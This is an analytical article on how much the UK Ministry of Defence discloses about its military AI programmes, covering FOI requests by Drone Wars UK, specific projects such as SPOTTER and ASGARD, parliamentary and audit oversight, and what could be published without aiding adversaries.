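The MOD had already released a much longer list on 11 January 2023, but only because Drone Wars UK asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The department's 2022 AI strategy had mentioned "over 200" AI research and development programmes. The group asked for their titles that August and received 73 five months later. In *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023), Drone Wars UK complained that the list "had to be prised out of MoD".

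Secrecy explains only part of the gap between 73 and 200. In its reply, the Ministry of Defence (2023) admitted that the figure of 200 was an estimate. Officials had counted about 140 activities in 2019 and assumed there were more, partly because the count left out some back-office projects. The ministry sent Drone Wars UK "the original list" with some titles removed. If that was the 2019 list, the ministry withheld about 67 titles and never had names for the other 60 or so.

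The list contains 73 titles but fewer than 73 separate AI projects. "Route Survey Tasking & Analytics" appears twice under slightly different names, and three entries concern the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research. Another entry is the MOD's digital training academy. Some projects had ended before the list came out. One title refers to "line 92", so the original list must have been longer.

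Drone Wars UK wrongly described SAPIENT, Dstl's sensor network, as one of the projects on the ministry's list. The error makes little difference, since Dstl has written openly about SAPIENT, but it is a reason to check the group's summaries against the original documents.

### How reliable is "Killing By Code"?

The group later published a dataset of 26 programmes and a briefing on Palantir in Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. It believed the dataset was the first published list of its kind. Unlike the earlier list of 73 titles, the dataset covers only programmes for fighting wars and briefly describes most of them.

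The count of 26 is correct but includes some overlaps. For instance, Atlantic Bastion is the second phase of Atlantic Net, and the Digital Targeting Web includes ASGARD. Only six titles appear on both this list and the earlier one. Drone Wars UK campaigns against these weapons and chose which programmes to include, so the dataset can't show how much of the MOD's AI is for combat. The earlier list had many entries on logistics, medicine and administration.

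The dataset also has gaps. In February 2026 Pollard named the five projects shortlisted in a "Defence AI sprint", including Underwater Acoustic Foundation Model and Autonomous Mission Execution. None of the five has an entry in the dataset, although the group last updated it in May.

The dataset's entries mostly match MOD sources where these exist. The government's account of WINTERMUTE agrees with the dataset's, and the ministry's 2023 list confirms that SPOTTER and ODYSSEY exist. The dataset is less reliable on what stage each programme has reached, and for several the only indication is that a system "appears" to be in use.

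### Three levels of disclosure

The table shows how much the public knows about five of the programmes that Drone Wars UK (2026) lists.

| Programme | Run by | What is public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | Defence Intelligence | Finds and identifies objects in satellite images | The MOD's 2022 AI strategy |
| ODYSSEY | Defence Intelligence | Shared intelligence data and tools to analyse it | Freedom of information and outreach to industry |
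| Deep Thought | RAF | Applies AI to electronic warfare data | Freedom of information, then an answer in Parliament |
| OMNIA | RAF | Only the name | Freedom of information |
| Organon | Army or RAF | Only the name | Freedom of information |

SPOTTER is the best described. It searches new satellite images and marks likely objects of interest for an analyst. It can also monitor chosen places for changes. If an airfield had 12 bombers on Monday and five on Tuesday, the software could alert an analyst who had not planned to check the airfield until Friday. A related project, SQUINTER, does similar work with radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Drone Wars UK thinks both are in use at Corsham, in Wiltshire. The MOD does not appear to have published which objects the two systems recognise or how often they are wrong.

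ODYSSEY is supposed to provide "Intelligence as a Service", so that people across defence can quickly get the intelligence that suits their role. The public description doesn't cover what the AI does, so ODYSSEY could be a very good search engine or something much more ambitious. It is separate from BAE Systems' Project Odyssey, which uses AI and virtual reality for training.

The MOD at first refused even to name Deep Thought. In May 2026 Drone Wars UK knew little about it except that it belonged to the RAF, but by early December UA.News was reporting Pollard's explanation of its purpose. Either the project had become less sensitive or the MOD had been too cautious before. OMNIA and Organon are still known only by name, and Drone Wars UK calls Organon an Army programme in its dataset but an RAF one in its launch article.

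In June 2025 Pollard told Parliament that intelligence assessments using AI must meet the same standards of objectivity, rigour and auditability as any others. These standards are a useful safeguard for the finished assessment, but an analyst cannot learn from them how many missile launchers the software missed.

### How far does freedom of information go?

Anyone can ask the MOD for information, but the law gives it several grounds for refusing. It must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest before withholding information about defence or international relations, but not before withholding information about the security and intelligence agencies. It can also refuse to say whether it holds the information.

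The MOD used all of these powers in its reply about the 73 projects. It also refused to explain its view of the public interest in more detail, saying the explanation would itself do harm. That may sometimes be true, but the refusal leaves the person who asked with very little to argue against.

A requester can ask the MOD to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and finally appeal to a tribunal. This sometimes works. When the MOD boasted in December 2023 of "over 30" drone programmes, Drone Wars UK asked for a list. It received 32 names after a long dispute in which the Commissioner threatened legal proceedings, according to Drone Wars UK's *FoI challenge shows MoD claim of “thousands of cutting edge” drones*.

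The Commissioner and the tribunal have also sided with the MOD. In May 2026 the Commissioner ruled that the MOD could refuse to confirm or deny holding information about anti-drone equipment at American air bases in Britain, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026). In 2017 a tribunal accepted that releasing some information about British drones would probably make the forces less effective, as Statewatch's *Information tribunal dismisses Drone Wars appeal over British drone secrecy* reported. Neither case was about AI, but the same exemptions would apply to requests about AI programmes.

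Some refusals to disclose are hard to understand. Officials used an AI program to help analyse submissions to the Strategic Defence Review but would not name it, saying this "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability", according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. Naming the program might help a hostile state look for weaknesses in it, but the program was segregated from other networks, which should have reduced the risk.

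MPs can often get an answer faster by sending a minister a written question. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty got a description of the RAF's planning project this way, according to UK Defence Journal's *RAF led Project BOYD to explore AI driven planning*. But a week after Pollard named AI Enabled Cyber Defence as one of the five sprint projects, he refused to tell Parliament what it covered.

Contract notices can be more informative, because companies need to know what they are bidding for. The notice for ASGARD's software described each of the contract's five lots. Drone Wars UK found that it gave a value of £180 million to £216 million, but could not tell whether this was for all five lots or for each. The higher figure is exactly 20% more than the lower, so the difference is probably VAT. At £180 million a lot, the total would be £900 million, more than twice the £370 million for ASGARD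 in the Defence Investment Plan, so the figure is more likely to cover all five lots. However, such contracts can have ceilings well above what a department expects to spend.

### Some of the information may not exist

A freedom of information request can only produce what a department has recorded. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a request in November 2026 showed that the MOD does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the AI's output.

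Suppose an AI tool invents a figure for Russian tank production, an official misses the mistake, and three later papers repeat it. With no central record of which papers used AI, it would be hard to find others with similar mistakes. This problem is likely to grow now that the MOD has told all its staff to use AI. The MOD could record the cases where AI supplied facts or analysis, but recording every minor use, such as spelling corrections, would be excessive.

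The MOD has had the same difficulty with its AI projects. It wrote in its 2022 strategy that AI had "no single overall owner" in the department. In January 2023 it told Drone Wars UK that it kept no central list of AI projects, because the technology could be used almost anywhere. Lord Coaker's figure of over 400 may come from a better count or be another estimate.

Civilian casualties are a more serious example. Action on Armed Violence, a British group that researches the harm weapons do, criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm (Overton, 2026, *Autonomous military targeting*). Without good records from before and after the forces adopt AI targeting, even officials with access to every secret couldn't tell whether the technology had made civilians safer.

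### Parliament, the auditors and the MOD's own checks

The House of Commons Defence Committee examines the MOD's spending, administration and policy. Its inquiry report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, found too few AI specialists in the department and little AI expertise in its buying decisions. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that this lack of expertise weakens the MOD's safety rules, because a buyer who can't judge a model can't properly apply the rules to it. The Defence Committee can publicise such problems and question ministers about them, but it does not test software. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees Defence Intelligence, which runs SPOTTER and ODYSSEY. It can see more secret material than the Defence Committee can, but it removes sensitive passages from its public reports.

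The National Audit Office is well placed to find out whether the MOD is wasting money. But its November report covered the whole investment plan, and the programmes labelled as AI are a tiny part of it. The public would learn much more from a separate audit of those programmes.

The government also has a public register of the algorithmic tools that departments use. It requires the MOD, among other departments, to publish entries, but its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions. In a batch of entries that the science and technology department announced in December 2024 (DSIT, 2024), the MOD's entry was for Textio, which Computer Weekly described as a writing assistant. The register is meant mainly for tools that affect the public, so it is unlikely to reveal much about weapons.

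Each main organisation in the MOD has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure it has suitable processes for following the ethical principles. The MOD published a summary of these officers' findings in October 2025. But the MOD's AI rulebook, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), does not list which systems comply with its policies, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether SPOTTER does.

The MOD used to get some outside criticism from its ethics advisory panel, which was supposed to meet quarterly and be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny", according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI*. Drone Wars UK now reports that the MOD has replaced the panel with the AI Expert Advisory Group. It criticises the MOD for apparently preferring experts to ethics, which is a little unfair because Knighton promised that the new group would include expertise in ethics. It would still be useful to know whether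 the group can publish its advice, particularly as Taskforce RAID is exempt from some of the usual controls.

The next scheduled disclosure is the first annual update on the Defence Investment Plan, due by July 2027. The government has promised that the update will cover changes in spending as well as progress, so it should show whether the AI programmes are still funded. But the MOD will be reporting on its own work, and may well omit the same information it left out of the plan.

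### What could the MOD publish without helping an enemy?

When Pollard refused in February to describe the cyber project, he argued that such details could harm national security by revealing what systems Britain has, how mature they are and how they matter to operations. This is a reasonable concern. If Russia learned that British software couldn't recognise launchers under a certain kind of netting, it would buy more of that netting. If it learned that a swarm was two years from service, it would know how long it had to prepare. An analyst can also find a weakness by combining facts that seem harmless separately.

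*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), from Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards all raise concerns about human control. These problems make one another worse. If a company builds the software and the MOD checks it under internal rules, the public must rely on the department's assurance that an officer is in charge.

Both sides have a point, because some information about AI is much more sensitive than the rest. The answers in the table are judgements, and the MOD would probably dispute some of them.

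| Fact | How it might help an enemy | Could the MOD publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI projects, by purpose and stage | Very little | Yes |
| Number that have passed legal review and independent tests | Very little | Yes |
| Share of software suggestions that officers reject, averaged over a year | A little | Probably |
| Overall error rate of one system | It would show how far to fear that system | Perhaps, after a delay |
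| Errors by weather, camouflage or type of target | It would show how to hide | No |

Some details that are already public look more useful to an enemy than the first two rows. The Army used the DART 250 attack drone with ASGARD in Estonia, and Drone Wars UK gives the drone's range as 250 km and its speed as more than 400 km/h. According to a write-up of the exercise that the group quotes, Anduril's Lattice software connected the units, Helsing's Altra identified targets, and a system called PRIISM handled legal reviews and estimates of collateral damage. An enemy commander could use the drone's range to decide where to put a headquarters, but would gain very little from knowing how many British AI systems had passed a legal review.

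In the United States, an auditor has published this kind of information. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in using their system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The auditors also found that the office that helps teach staff about those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

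Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the findings gave Congress specific problems to ask about, and they seem unlikely to help an adversary avoid detection. The National Audit Office could ask the teams behind ten British projects the same questions.
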